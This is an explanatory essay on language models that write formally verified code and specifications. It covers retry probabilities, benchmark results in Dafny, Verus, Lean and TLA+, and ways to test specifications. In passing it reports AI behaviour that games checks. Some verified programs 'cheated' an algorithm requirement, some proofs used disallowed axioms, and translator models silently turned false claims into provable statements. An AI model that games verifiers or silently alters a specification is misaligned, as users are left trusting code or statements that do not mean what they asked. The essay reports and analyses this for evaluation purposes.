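Suppose each try has a 30% chance of producing a correct program that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects the rest. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

So a model that usually fails can still be very useful, as long as something reliable rejects its failures.

Now suppose the specification is weak, and another 10% of tries produce a wrong program that satisfies it. Write c for the chance of a correct accepted program, w for the chance of a wrong accepted one, and r for the chance of a rejection. The loop stops at try k with probability rᵏ⁻¹(c + w), and it stops there with a wrong program with probability rᵏ⁻¹w. Dividing the second by the first gives

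w / (c + w) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%

The try number cancels out, so a quarter of accepted programs are wrong however many tries we allow. Retrying only replaces programs that were rejected.

The weak specification also makes the loop look better. With ten tries, it raises the chance that the loop accepts a program from 97% to 99.4%, but lowers the chance of ending up with a correct program from 97% to about 75%. The loop stops at the first program that passes, so it can accept a wrong program before generating a correct one.

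All of this assumes that the tries are independent and that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always succeeds on 30% of tasks and never succeeds on the others. Its average success rate per try is still 30%, but after ten tries it has solved only 30% of the tasks.

*LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, a study from Karlsruhe by Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, comes closer to this second picture. It uses 57 formal specifications from 15 Java methods. Each specification covers one small step, such as an assignment or a call to another method, because in this approach a person has already laid out the loops and branches. The researchers asked each of four models from 2026 for code ten times per specification, each time in a new conversation and without passing on error messages. KeY, a verifier for Java, accepted 78.9% of the runs for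 Claude Opus 4.7, 71.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.9% for Grok 4.3 and 67.4% for GPT-5.5. An older, non-neural synthesis method solved only 6 of the 57 tasks, mainly because it can't handle arrays or method calls.

All ten Claude runs succeeded on 37 of the 57 tasks, and all ten failed on eight. If each run had had an independent 78.9% chance of success, all ten would have succeeded on only about 9% of the tasks, or five, and all ten would have failed on practically none. Retrying each task up to ten times would therefore have solved 49 tasks, or 86%, instead of practically all of them. Kodetzki and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting alone may not be enough, and suggest better prompts or simpler specifications.

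Errors from a weak specification are probably also concentrated in certain tasks. If a specification allows a shortcut that the model tends to find, nearly every accepted program for that task will be wrong, while the programs for other tasks are fine. The 25% figure is best read as an average over many tasks.

Retrying from scratch can also produce the same answers repeatedly. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, the same request many times. On one task, its 516 answers included only two distinct ones.

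Giving the model the error messages from earlier tries deliberately makes each new try depend on them, and whether this helps depends on the model. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave two models up to 15 rounds of repair. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds, and its repairs did no better than fresh starts on the same budget. Zhao, Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the error messages as little more than a signal to try again.

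A long conversation can also keep a model on a bad strategy. In Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked on 62 tasks about very large numbers. It solved 20 of them within 20 calls per task and 22 more in the next ten calls, so stopping at 20 would have badly underestimated it. Yao suggests that the model kept extending its first strategy for a long time before switching to one that worked.

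### Scores, and how quickly they go out of date

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some come from older verification benchmarks, others from programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models on the tasks that compiled and passed quality checks. In their abstract, they report success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean.

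In these numbers, a task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean (both GPT-5). The Lean figures leave out one large collection with weaker specifications, on which GPT-5 solved 38%. The length of a specification was a poor predictor of how hard the task was, but longer solutions failed more often.

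In a side experiment, the researchers added an English description to the formal specification. With all nine models counted together, the Dafny score on those tasks went from 87.3% to 86.6%, which was not a significant difference. This isn't very surprising, because English doesn't help much with finding an invariant. Another likely benefit of a description would be to steer a model away from a loophole and towards the program that people wanted, but the experiment couldn't have detected this because the verifier accepts both. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions, they found that about 9% of the specifications were weak enough to allow such loopholes.

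The Lean score is the most out of date. In May 2026, Yao reran 423 of the Lean tasks, choosing parts of the benchmark with better specifications. In nearly the original loop, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see all its earlier attempts instead of only the latest, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful lemmas. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks using ten calls per task, at a cost of about 15 cents a task, and 95.0% using 50 calls.

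So most of the failures in the original loop came from the way people were using the model. Yao also tried a more elaborate design, in which one copy of the model directed several others, each exploring a different proof strategy. The first version solved only 67.8%, because the copies had to share the same 50 calls.

Newer models' results still depend on the software around them. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in a software-verification subset through one coding interface and 67 through another. Claude Opus 5 also solved all 100, for $111 in total, but only 96 solutions counted after the evaluators excluded proofs that used disallowed axioms.

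The vericoding benchmark has different tasks for each of its three languages, so its scores don't show whether Lean is harder than Dafny or just had harder problems. To compare the languages on the same tasks, Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri. Experts wrote specifications of 77 classical algorithms, including sorting, balanced trees, shortest paths and maximum flow, with the same preconditions and postconditions in all three languages. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with about half as many rounds of repair, solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the other two. Dafny was therefore easier for these models. The tasks were harder than most in the vericoding benchmark, and scores on advanced graph algorithms were close to zero in every language.

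By August the best Lean score was 48.1%, which Li, Yang and colleagues (*P³*, 2026) obtained by having Claude Opus 4.7 plan the program and the proof together. In October, Yao, Holzer and colleagues reported between 80.5% and 93.5%, depending on the model. Their task was easier in that the system only had to find proofs for programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had already written and people had checked by hand. Their highest score came from a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which proved 72 of the 77 programs correct for $48 in total. The same system also proved every program correct in two simpler Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA. In an earlier experiment on VERINA, described in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three provers proved 159 of the 183 entries that were free of errors.

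Language models can also write verified code for graph algorithms, at least with a person supervising. In November 2026, Wesselink and colleagues reported on 37 complex algorithms, mostly about graphs, that they worked through in Dafny with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. One is Hopcroft and Tarjan's notoriously intricate test of whether a graph stays connected when any two of its vertices are removed. Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. The team chose the algorithms, and a person approved each specification and sometimes told the model to change its approach, so the results can't be compared with AlgoVeri's success rate. But the scores from February are no longer good evidence that such algorithms are out of reach.

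### Language models and symbolic tools

Computer scientists were generating programs from specifications long before language models could write code. Their symbolic tools search systematically through possible programs or build one using logical rules. Like CompCert, many of these tools guarantee that any program they return is correct, although they may run out of time and return nothing.

Egolf and colleagues compared such tools with GPT-5 and Qwen on four kinds of task. The first is to build a finite-state machine from a specification made up of rules about behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The machine must obey the rules whatever inputs arrive. The second is to find a short expression that satisfies a logical formula and uses only permitted operations. The third is to fill in the missing parts of a distributed protocol in TLA+, and the fourth is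 to write recursive functions on lists and trees.

| Task | Number of tasks | Symbolic tool | GPT-5, one try | Qwen, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines from rules over time | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Expressions satisfying a formula | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of TLA+ protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

The symbolic tools ran on ordinary processors and were usually much faster. The state-machine tool took 4.6 seconds on average when it succeeded, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5.

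GPT-5 may have done worst on state machines because they look least like anything people write. It solved 229 when it described the machine in a fairly readable language, but only 150 when it had to use a format of numbered logic gates. On the recursive functions, Qwen usually needed only one try, while the symbolic tool went through nearly 500 candidates on average. A model trained on thousands of list-reversing functions can write one immediately, but the symbolic tool has to search for it every time.

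This comparison somewhat favors the symbolic tools. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and it had one try per task, no error messages and a limit on how much it could write, which it reached without giving an answer on 72 of the state machines. Yao's experience with GPT-5.4 suggests that a newer model given error messages and repeated tries would do far better, though how much better on state machines is unknown.

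The methods also fail on different tasks. On the TLA+ protocols, the language models solved 17 tasks that the symbolic tool missed, and the tool solved 16 that both models missed. A verifier can check programs from either method, so it makes sense to run both and keep whatever passes.

### Why tries fail

Some failures are plain misreadings of the specification. The order of quantifiers is easy to get wrong. "There is a key that opens every door" and "for every door there is a key that opens it" differ only in that order, but a program that returns a different key for each door satisfies only the second. Boundary cases are also easy to get wrong. A search function might have to return the position of a value, or −1 if the value is absent. If its loop stops one element early, it returns −1 when asked for 7 in the list [4, 7]. Dafny will reject it, since the specification allows −1 only for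 absent values. When a verifier checks each attempt and the model can try again, mistakes like these take one more try to fix.

Sometimes the verifier rejects a correct program. This accounts for 87 of the 643 failed runs in the Karlsruhe study. The models had to write one step of a factorial function, and they correctly called a recursive helper function that was already available. But the helper had no specification of its own, and KeY can't automatically reason about recursive calls without one. If we count these runs as successes, GPT-5.5's success rate rises from 67.4% to 72.6%.

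More often, the verifier could prove the program correct if it had the right invariant. Li and colleagues explain this with two ways of finding the largest number in a list. One is a recursive program that returns the greater of the first element and the largest number in the rest of the list. Induction on the list proves this program correct directly, because the induction hypothesis describes exactly the recursive call on the rest of the list.

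The other program scans the list while keeping a running maximum, starting from the first element. It is shorter, and many programmers would prefer it. But the induction fails because the running maximum may change after one step, and the induction hypothesis only covers starting from the first element. The proof needs a more general lemma: for every starting value v and every list, the result is either v or a member of the list, and it is at least as large as v and every member. This lemma is needed only because of how the program is written, and nothing in the specification suggests it.

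A model that writes the program before planning the proof can end up with a program that is hard to prove correct. Li and colleagues have the model outline both before it writes either, and choose the program whose proof looks easiest. This solved between 3 and 8 percentage points more tasks than planning the program alone. On one AlgoVeri task, deletion from a balanced tree, an attempt to prove the program afterwards reached 6,344 lines without finishing, while the jointly planned version took 1,105 lines.

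In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) tried a simpler approach, writing each program several ways to see which versions verified. They had a model write four programs for each of 73 tasks, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. All of them passed their tests before verification. Of the 292 programs, 96 verified at once, and the total rose to 154 after up to two rounds of repair. At least one version verified for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style, which is a modest gain for writing four times as many programs. Some of the programs that never verified may have been wrong, but a failed proof is still weak evidence that a program is incorrect.

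Wrong invariants also waste time, because a model can spend many rounds trying to prove something false. Wesselink and colleagues catch many of them with little effort by testing each proposed invariant before attempting a proof. They run a Python copy of the program on random inputs and check whether the invariant holds. They also run the loop body once from slightly altered states in which the invariant holds, and check whether it still holds afterward. An invariant that passes both tests may still be false, but it is worth trying to prove.

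The kinds of errors a model makes depend on the language. When Zhao and colleagues sorted Gemini's errors, those in Dafny were mostly syntax errors at first and mostly logical errors after a few rounds. In Verus, the model kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds, probably because it had to satisfy both Rust's and Verus's rules and had seen little Verus code in training. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist. Yao's library search is an obvious remedy, and it may explain part of the improvement in Lean results since then.

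A program can pass the verifier and still be far too slow, like the sorting program that could take 77 years. The slow program may also be easier to verify. For example, searching a sorted list by checking every element takes a much simpler proof than binary search, which repeatedly halves the range. Li and colleagues added an English instruction about the method or speed they wanted, because models sometimes met the specification with algorithms that take exponential time. AlgoVeri uses a second language model to judge whether a verified program uses the algorithm named in the task. In Dafny, 43 of Gemini's 77 programs passed the verifier, and only 31 of those also passed the judge. The other 12 either cheated or used a simpler algorithm. A simpler algorithm is fine if the user cares only about meeting the specification, but people who ask for binary search usually have long lists, for which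 checking every element is slow.

### When there is no verifier

Many people give a model a formal specification and then use the code without any proof, often because their programming language has no verifier. The specification still helps, since it defines exactly what the code should do with an empty list. But without a verifier, retrying doesn't improve the odds. In the example above, ten tries gave a 97% chance of success because the verifier could identify a correct program. Without it, about three of the ten programs are correct, but there is no way of knowing which three, so someone who takes the first program has a 30% chance of getting a correct one.

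How a model fails also matters more without a verifier. With one, an empty reply and a wrong program each use up one try, but without one the empty reply is much better, because the user at least knows about it. In the Karlsruhe study, Claude had the most successful runs, but it returned code in 540 of its 570 runs, and 80 of those pieces (15%) were wrong. GPT-5.5 had the fewest successful runs. It returned nothing 124 times, and 32 of the 446 pieces of code it did return (7%) were wrong. (Both counts assume that the factorial code KeY couldn't prove is correct. Some of the wrong pieces refer to objects incorrectly, and a compiler would probably catch a few of those.) So the best model to use with a verifier may not be the best one without.

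Even without a proof, a specification can help check code, because its postconditions can serve as the properties in property-based testing. Wesselink and colleagues test their programs this way before starting the proof. Such a test would quickly expose a version of `Largest` that starts from 0, if some of the random lists contain only negative numbers.

The program can also check its own answers while people are using it. For `Largest`, this takes one more pass through the list, and if the check fails, the program can stop instead of returning a wrong number. Some specifications can't be checked this way. For example, a condition on all integers can't be tested one integer at a time, and Zhao and colleagues warn that replacing it with a condition on a few chosen values weakens the specification. A check at the end also doesn't help if the program never reaches it.

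## Having a language model write the specification

The vericoding loop starts from a finished formal specification, but most people start with a paragraph of English. They can ask a language model to turn the paragraph into a specification and then run the loop on the result. A verifier checks that the code meets the specification, but nothing comparable checks that the specification matches the English.

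### Why no tool can settle it

A verifier can compare code with a specification because both have exact meanings. English doesn't, so no program can prove that a specification matches an English description. When a benchmark includes an expert's formal version of the description, researchers use a prover to check whether the model's specification is equivalent to it. But the expert's version, like any we wrote ourselves, is also a translation that someone has to check against the English. *SemantEq* (2026), a paper on comparing formal statements, notes that Lean's kernel checks a proof but not whether the formal statement matches the informal problem.

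Tools can check that a specification is well formed, but many wrong specifications are well formed too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) The faithful version assumes that the set isn't empty. The second drops this assumption and is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point where a function could attain a maximum. The third swaps the quantifiers, so each y needs only some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), rather than one x that works for every y, and this is trivial because x can be y.

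According to the paper, current translation pipelines accept all three. Failed proofs will probably expose the false version, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, but a prover will finish the trivial one immediately.

People make mistakes in translation too, as the engineers who wrote the TLA+ specification of the EV7 protocol did. So it matters how often models make them and which kinds go undetected.

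### How a false claim became provable

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a small example. It starts from a correct step of reasoning: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 45. This holds because 3ˣ⁺² = 3ˣ × 3² = 5 × 9. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. A faithful translation of a false claim is a false statement, but Kimina produced a true one:

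for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

It is true for the following reasons:

1. The equation 3ˣ = 5 has one solution, x ≈ 1.465, so x has to be a real number. Kimina declared it a natural number.
2. For natural x, the values of 3ˣ are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. They skip 5.
3. The assumption 3ˣ = 5 therefore never holds.
4. An "if A then B" statement is false only when A holds and B doesn't. Here A never holds, so the statement is true for every x.

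To prove the claim in Lean, a prover derives a contradiction from 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from a contradiction. The same proof would work with any other number in place of 51. If Kimina had declared x a real number, a prover could have refuted the claim by taking x = log₃ 5, for which 3ˣ⁺² is 45. Kimina did declare x a real number when the researchers gave it the correct step.

The equivalent for a program is a vacuous specification, such as one whose precondition requires a list to be both empty and non-empty. Dafny will verify any code against it. The author may find out only when other code calls the method and can't satisfy the precondition.

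To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean. An automatic prover then tried to prove each translation or its negation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the researchers counted the translation as a "silent correction".

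All four small models trained for translation made many silent corrections. One of them, Goedel, did best on the correct steps but also made the most silent corrections on the three harder problem sets. The likely cause is training that rewards provable statements. The four general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) made far fewer silent corrections.

The test catches only some unfaithful translations. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator would get a perfect score if it turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1.

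Silent correction would also be a problem in software, because requirements contain mistakes. For example, a customer might ask for a compression program that makes every file shorter, which no program can do. If the model writes "never longer than the original" instead and doesn't mention the change, a program that changes nothing will meet the specification, and the customer won't learn that the request was impossible.

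### Specifications for programming problems

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how well models write program specifications. They asked six models to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The models could run Verus and revise their work, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

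The researchers graded the specifications by running them. A Verus specification is a logical formula, not a program, so they extended a Verus feature that compiles such formulas into ordinary Rust. They could then check whether a specification accepted a particular input and output.

Many of the test cases came from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that competitors design to break someone else's program after it passes the official tests. If the site rules a hack invalid, the precondition should reject that input. If the hack is valid and the program's output is wrong, the postcondition should reject that output. The average problem had 21 invalid inputs, 80 valid ones, 55 wrong outputs and 78 correct ones, and a specification had to classify all of them correctly.

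Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, and they often failed because their specifications didn't compile.

Each kind of mistake has a different consequence. The last two columns give the average share of each kind of test case that the model's specifications handled correctly.

| Mistake | Consequence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex |
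|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition allows an invalid input | Correct code may fail to verify | 90.9% | 82.6% |
| Precondition excludes a valid input | Verified code may fail on that input | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Postcondition accepts a wrong output | Wrong code can verify | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Postcondition rejects a correct output | Correct code may fail to verify | 89.2% | 87.8% |

All six models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, though for Gemini the difference was only two or three points. Preconditions were probably easier because contest problems list their input limits, while the postcondition has to capture the whole task. Software requirements seldom list what the program may assume, so preconditions may not be easier to write from them.

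One problem is to split the numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. The specification GPT-5.3 Codex wrote required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the specification accepted the pair 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

In another problem, the input is a list of stick lengths, and the program must choose four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a helper function for comparing two rectangles by this measure but never used it. Its specification accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, which scores about 17.1, when the list also contained sticks for a 1 by 1 square, which scores 16. The specification from the open model Kimi K2.6 required only two pairs of equal numbers, so it accepted a rectangle whose sides were all −1.

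A third problem guarantees that at least n − 1 of the n rectangles in the input share a point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini left this guarantee out of the precondition. A correct program may rely on the guarantee, and such a program can't be proved correct without it. On a fourth problem, Gemini wrote a postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 found a simpler one that worked.

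Many of these failures don't come from misunderstanding the problem. The study looked at 187 problems that have one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (82%). Writing the program may be easier because models have far more programs than specifications to learn from, though the study didn't test this.

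Asking a model to check the specification helps, but not enough. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications that compiled, it approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones (26%) and 310 of the 336 that passed every test. Keeping only the approved specifications would have cut the share of wrong ones from 36% to 14%. A different model might have judged better, since it would be less likely to repeat GPT-5.3 Codex's misreadings.

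### Statements that compile but mean something else

The Codeforces results come from models of early 2026. For newer ones, the best evidence is about mathematics. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from advanced textbooks into Lean. They built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library, request a draft from a specialized translator and read the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% also satisfied two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The first version of the paper, from June 2026, used 400 statements and reported 89.5% and 60.5%.)

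The judges rejected 67 translations that compiled, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of them were wrong. Some of the errors are hard to see. One textbook statement is that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but Lean's library defines an inverse for every matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

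Compiler error messages helped less than the compile rate suggests. With this feedback as its only tool, GPT-5.2 increased the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203, but the number that also satisfied the judges rose only from 45 to 127. So 67 of the 149 additional statements that compiled did not satisfy the judges. A model that revises until the errors stop may produce a statement that compiles but doesn't have the intended meaning.

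In October 2026 the researchers tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. About 95% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's statements. GPT-5.2 had scored 20.7% without tools.

Even that figure probably understates the newer models' accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge, GPT-5.2, rejected, and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge and the rest to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous as written. One reviewer was checking its own work, and the review missed about one error in six on cases that humans had labelled. But there is independent evidence that the judge made mistakes. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, even though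 Lean proved the two equivalent.

This is what we should expect when the translator improves and the judge doesn't. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose f and m are both 10%, so the judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of the rejections are real errors, so someone who rewrote every rejected specification would mostly be rewriting correct ones. The share of accepted translations that are wrong also falls, from 4.5% to 0.1%.

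Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the newer models may have seen these public textbooks in training. Software is also harder in one respect, because a textbook theorem usually states its assumptions, while "return the largest number in a list" doesn't say what to do with an empty list. Still, the drop in confirmed errors is large, and I expect the newer models to beat the May scores on the Codeforces problems too.

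### What the TLA+ scores measure

The lowest scores come from TLA+. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models. They reported that only 8.6% of the specifications were semantically correct, on average, for 25 open models under one of four prompt styles, on 26 test systems from a collection of 205. The best of these 25 models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, passed on 14 of the 26 systems.

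Under the other three styles, the open models never passed, but the paper attributes at least 97% of those failures to problems with the test set-up, such as modules that TLC couldn't find. GPT-5 passed on 7 of the 26 systems under one of these styles. The other commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.1, passed on at most 3. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about what models can do now.

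The same group improved the test a month later in *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models prose descriptions of 100 systems, and TLC checked each answer using a configuration file written for the original specification. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed on 16% of the systems.

A configuration file refers to parts of a specification by name, and the models had to guess some of the names. One model wrote a specification of a clock that parsed, but it called the main formula `Spec` where the file used `HC`, and it added a constant that the file didn't define. Among the three strongest models, 64% of failures were well-formed specifications with mismatched names. When the researchers supplied the names, Claude's score rose only to 26%. The models had most trouble with the larger systems. Without the names, the three strongest models together passed on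 25% of the basic systems and 2% of the rest.

### Obvious properties and subtle ones

A specification can also be faithful to the request and still be hardly worth checking, as Hillel Wayne argues in the newsletter post *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026). Wayne teaches and consults on TLA+, and notes that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". Wayne finds that almost every specification written by AI includes properties that could hardly fail.

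The main example is a public project with a specification in Alloy, a language for describing structures such as access rules. It defines the rule for importing a snapshot of data as

canImport = unsigned imports are allowed, or the snapshot is signed

It then checks that the import is refused if unsigned imports are not allowed and the snapshot is not signed. This follows from the definition, whatever the rest of the system does. The project's TLA+ specification has a similar problem. One step sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block", and the property to check is that `decision` is "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. Such a check can catch little more than a forgotten update.

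TLA+ is worth using for properties that fail because two processes interleave badly or because a mistake takes effect several steps later. Wayne contrasts the project with a specification that Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, produced with AI. One property in Huang's specification is that a read never returns an older version of the data than one already committed. A system can violate this through a combination of steps that each look fine, so checking the property can reveal a problem the designer didn't know about.

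Wayne partly accepts the objection that the users are at fault, because experts do get better specifications out of the same models. But the help is limited if people need to know formal methods before a model can help them. Wayne also reports working with a client and failing to get Claude to write a good liveness property (one that requires something to happen eventually), even with explicit instructions. Wayne ends the post by acknowledging that all this might be out of date by June.

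The data support part of the charge. The three strongest models in *TLA+-Bench* produced 30 specifications that passed. Bisharat and colleagues found that nine of these described a system that never leaves its initial state, so almost any invariant would hold in it. Another nine passed only a type check, for example that a counter is always a number. The second group is weaker evidence about the models, because the configuration file determined which properties TLC checked. The specification that allowed 3 and 6 as a pair also fits the pattern, since its author found an easy condition close to the right one.

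None of these studies measured which properties a model chooses when nobody names them, and the Codeforces problems involve no concurrency or failures. That part of the criticism rests on Wayne's experience with clients and public projects, which I think is good evidence about what beginners got from the models of early 2026 but weak evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.

Better prompting also only partly solves the problem. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Verus experts wrote a prompt that explained how specifications go wrong and recommended a strategy, and the models had documentation and a worked example. The best model still failed on 22% of the problems. A model reviewing the specifications caught about three quarters of the wrong ones.

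Huang's example suggests a more useful kind of help. An engineer who has never seen TLA+ could write the English sentence "A read never returns older data than what was already committed." Huang's contribution may have been knowing that this property was at risk. If so, people who know their system well can supply the properties in English and leave the notation to the model. They can describe specific problems, such as a lost message, a crash between two writes or two customers buying the last ticket, and say what must still be true afterwards. Wayne's difficulty with liveness suggests that this won't always be enough.

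### What to do at this step

No tool can check the translation, so a person has to. It helps to turn the check into questions that don't require reading logic.

The most useful request is for inputs and outputs that the specification should accept, and others that it should reject. A person decides whether each case is right, and a program then runs the specification on them. The cases it should reject matter because they expose weak specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, the models could test their specifications on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification should accept. Grading only on cases of that kind would have raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 57.8% to 76.6%.

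A good non-example is a near miss. For the pairing problem, the pair 3 and 6 exposes the fault, but 4 and 6 doesn't, because even the faulty specification rejects it. One way to find near misses is to write, for each clause of the requirement, an output that violates only that clause. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few dozen test cases of each kind would have caught most of the faulty specifications that their full set caught. Even a single valid input is worth trying, because if the precondition accepts it, the precondition isn't vacuous.

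Next, the model should list every assumption in the specification, including the type of each variable and any library definition that behaves unusually. Listing "x is a natural number" would have exposed the error in the Kimina example to anyone who tried to solve 3ˣ = 5. Comparing the list with the requirement can also reveal missing assumptions, such as the guarantee about the rectangles. The model should also list any place where the requirement was ambiguous or impossible, and be instructed to ask about it instead of repairing it.

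Another check is to translate the specification back into English, preferably with a different model that hasn't been given the original request, since a model that has may just repeat it. For the stick problem, the translation would be something like "four sticks from the list that form a rectangle", and a reader would notice that the requirement of the smallest P²/S is missing. But this check can miss differences hidden in definitions. The statement about matrices would probably be translated as "closed under products and inverses", exactly as in the textbook.

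It can also help to ask for the specification several times. In three attempts at each problem, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote at least one correct specification for 75.6% of the problems, but three correct ones for only 34.8%. No verifier can pick out the correct one, but a program can search for inputs and outputs on which the versions differ, and a person can decide whether each should be allowed. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence because they can share an error. Two different models, for example, left out the same guarantee about the rectangles.

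Once someone has approved the specification, the model shouldn't be able to change it, just as it can't in the vericoding loop. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a model extracts constraints from the requirement, turns them into a Verus specification, and reviews and refines it. The specification is then frozen before coding starts.

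## Testing whether a specification says enough

Before freezing a specification, its author can test it, much as a programmer tests code. The six procedures below are in the order in which one would run them. The running example is a request to remove the duplicates from a list of customer numbers while keeping the order. Suppose a model drafts this:

```
method Dedup(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
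  requires forall x :: x in xs && x > 0
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] != ys[j]
  ensures forall x :: x in ys ==> x in xs
```

The author wants the precondition to mean that customer numbers are positive. The postconditions require that the output contain no duplicates and that every output value come from the input.

### Find an input that the precondition allows

A method that calls `Dedup([3, 1, 3, 2])` tests the precondition, because Dafny has to prove the precondition at the call. Here it can't. The draft has `&&` where it needs `==>`, so it requires every integer to be both in the list and positive. No list satisfies that, so every program meets the specification vacuously. With `==>`, only the integers in the list have to be positive, and Dafny allows the call.

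*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks for contradictory assumptions by adding `assert false` to the end of a method that relies on the precondition. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other. But Dafny can fail to detect a contradiction, so a successful call with a real input is better evidence that they are consistent.

Finding one input that the precondition allows doesn't show that it allows every input it should. A draft that required a non-empty list would pass the test above, so the empty list is worth trying too.

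The test takes seconds and rarely finds anything. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write specifications and proofs for 762 existing Rust functions, using several prompts and workflows. Of 13,716 attempts, 7,081 passed Verus and contained the required function. Only 104 of these (1.5%) had a precondition that Verus could prove always false or a postcondition it could prove always true.

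### Try known right and wrong answers

Next, write down several outputs for one input, decide which are right, and see which of them the specification accepts.

| Output for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Right? | Draft specification |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | Yes | Accepts |
| [3, 1, 3, 2] | No, 3 occurs twice | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 2, 9] | No, 9 is new | Rejects |
| [3, 1] | No, 2 is missing | Accepts |

The last row exposes a gap. Nothing in the draft requires the output to keep every value, so the author adds a third postcondition:

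```
  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x in ys
```

This procedure finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Nobody here tried an output in the wrong order, so the specification still accepts [1, 2, 3]. The procedure mainly takes up the time of the person who decides which answers are right.

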